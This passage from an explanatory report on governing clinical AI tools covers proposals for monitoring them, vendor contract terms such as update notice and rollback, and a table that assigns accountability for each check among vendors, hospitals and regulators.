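Coleman and Pencina propose limiting monitoring to AI devices that are both unpredictable and capable of meaningful harm. They call a device unpredictable if it may give different outputs for the same input, either immediately or after a long interval. Other devices would stay under the ordinary safety rules.

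One proposal divides the monitored devices into two groups. The first contains devices whose basic design stays the same but whose outputs may adapt as they analyse new data. These devices would be retested at intervals on the vendor's original test cases, to confirm that the results were still acceptable. The intervals would lengthen for devices that stayed stable. The tests would not require hospitals to see the vendor's code or the vendor to see patients' records.

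The second group contains devices that are unpredictable by design. Hospitals would record these devices' wrong outputs, safety events and signs of declining performance in real use. Results from both groups would go into the pair's proposed registry. The FDA would set broad goals, and groups of hospitals, vendors and technology companies would run the system day to day. A supplier of electronic records could collect much of the data.

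Cost gets more attention in this proposal than in most. Coleman and Pencina worry that if monitoring is expensive, rich health systems will adopt AI while smaller ones fall behind. Reusing labelled test cases saves much of the expert time a hospital would need to prepare its own, and a shared registry makes it harder for one party to hide a poor result.

The plan would be less reliable at finding a bad update. A locked bleed detector gives the same answer to the same scan until the vendor replaces the model, so it isn't clear whether the plan would cover this kind of detector. If it did, the original test cases might miss the fault, because the new version would already have passed the vendor's own test. Like any fixed set of cases, they would miss an upstream change.

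The lengthening intervals between tests can also delay the discovery of a faulty update. Suppose the tests take place after one, three, seven and fifteen months. If the faulty update arrives just after the seven-month test, the next test is eight months away, and by then the example service's tool will have missed about 70 more bleeds than the old version would have. Restarting the short intervals after every update would fix this, and the registry should also require fresh local cases.

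### Contract terms that close the gap

Hospitals and vendors don't have to wait for regulators. A contract can require the vendor to share information before anyone suspects a fault, and it can cover a note drafter as easily as a medical device. Five terms matter most:

- **Notice.** The vendor announces every change to the model, threshold, prompt or foundation model, with at least 30 days' warning for ordinary updates and a faster route for urgent security fixes.
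- **A test period.** The vendor makes both versions available, and the new one goes live only when the hospital accepts it or an agreed deadline passes.
- **Version logs.** Every result carries the date, the version and the settings that produced it.
- **Data for audit.** The hospital can export the scores for all cases, including those the tool did not flag, and may share its findings with regulators and other hospitals.
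- **Rollback.** The vendor keeps the old version ready to use for a stated period after the switch.

The deadline in the second term is a compromise. A vendor can't support ten old versions while it waits for ten hospitals to test the new one. But if silence counts as acceptance under the contract after only a week, the test period is of little use.

The rollback period should be long enough for the hospital to find a fault. The example service's three-sigma chart has an 8.7% chance of detecting the faulty update in any one week. If the vendor removes the old version after 30 days, there is about a 70% chance that no alert will have gone off by then. After 13 weeks the chance is still about 31%, and after 26 weeks about 9%.

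A vendor may reasonably refuse to keep an old version for six months. The hospital can manage with 13 weeks if it schedules a human review at eight weeks, when it should have enough bleeds to compare the versions. Without a review, the 13 weeks may run out before anyone knows that the old version was better. After that, the vendor should still keep an archived copy where it can, so that investigators can rerun individual scans.

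Permission to share findings deserves as much attention as the technical terms. If a confidentiality clause prevents a hospital from telling nearby hospitals about 32 missed bleeds, each of them has to find the fault on its own.

Contracts also determine who pays, since a clause may cap the vendor's liability or make the hospital cover the vendor's losses in a lawsuit. Such a clause generally can't stop an injured patient from suing, and the EU directive does not let a vendor use a contract to exclude its liability to that patient. But the clause can leave the hospital paying for a fault that only the vendor could have prevented. A fairer clause would make the vendor pay for faults in the model and the hospital pay for harm from settings it changed.

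A purchasing group or a national health service could negotiate standard terms with vendors for small hospitals, and vendors might prefer one set of terms to hundreds.

### One accountable party for each check

The table below assigns each check to one accountable party, the person or organisation that must answer for it if it is not done, though others may do the work. The clinical lead is the senior clinician in charge of the tool, such as a radiologist for the head-scan software. A lead hospital is a well-equipped hospital that tests updates for the other members of its regional network.

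| Check | Accountable party | In a small hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Test each version and publish results by equipment and patient group | Vendor | Vendor |
| Detect changes to the foundation model | Vendor | Vendor |
| Give notice of every update | Vendor | Vendor |
| Log versions and settings, and check them after installation | IT manager | IT manager |
| Warn the clinical lead about upstream changes | Manager of the scanner or record system | Manager of the scanner or record system |
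| Compare the accuracy of the old and new versions on hospital cases | Clinical lead | Lead hospital |
| Decide whether to accept the update | Clinical lead | Clinical lead |
| Keep automatic alerts working | IT manager | Platform supplier |
| Review cases on a schedule when there is no alert | Clinical lead | Lead hospital, using cases from every member |
| Compare results between hospitals | Regional network or registry | Regional network or registry |
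| Report doubtful results for individual patients | Treating or reporting clinician | Treating or reporting clinician |
| Confirm that the hospital's checks have taken place | Medical director | Medical director |
| Inspect the vendor's evidence, where the tool is a device | Regulator | Regulator |

In the table, the vendor is responsible for checks that require knowledge of the model, and the hospital is responsible for those that require diagnoses or knowledge of local equipment. The vendor has a commercial reason to prefer a good result, so it does not control the scheduled review. Individual clinicians must report what they notice, but they are not expected to detect a slow decline from one patient's scan.

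In a small hospital, the clinical lead still decides whether to accept an update, even when another hospital has tested it. The staff who tested it don't know that the small hospital has an older scanner or no radiologist at night.

### Objections to this division

Hospitals may object that the table gives them too much work, as the American Hospital Association's letter suggests, but sharing the tests would reduce the total. Suppose a full comparison and review takes 40 staff hours for each update. If 200 hospitals all do it, they spend 8,000 hours. If ten lead hospitals do it and the other 190 each spend four hours on settings and a small local reference set, the total is 1,160 hours.

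If vendors pay for the lead hospitals' time, a hospital that depends on that money may hesitate to publish a bad result. The network should collect the money from all vendors, choose the test sites itself, and commit, before it knows the outcome, to publishing every comparison.

Another objection is that written reviews create evidence for lawsuits. If a hospital finds 32 missed bleeds, a patient's lawyer could use the written review against it, which gives hospitals a reason not to look. A duty to review works partly by removing that option. American law also protects some information that hospitals report to listed patient safety organisations, so that they can investigate errors more openly. This protection is limited and does not cover ordinary medical records.

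Dividing the checks can let everyone blame someone else, as some vendors will argue, especially when a committee of ten shares one task. The risk is smaller if the hospital assigns each check to a single post. If a check belongs to a particular radiologist instead, the scheduled review may stop when that radiologist changes jobs. The medical director's check exists mainly to catch such lapses.

The small-hospital column is the weakest part, because many places have no network or lead hospital. If a hospital there can't wait for a similar site to test the update, it should avoid uses in which a missing flag could delay urgent care without anyone noticing. For head scans, that may mean letting the tool move suspicious cases up the reading queue while a radiologist still reads every unflagged scan within a fixed time.
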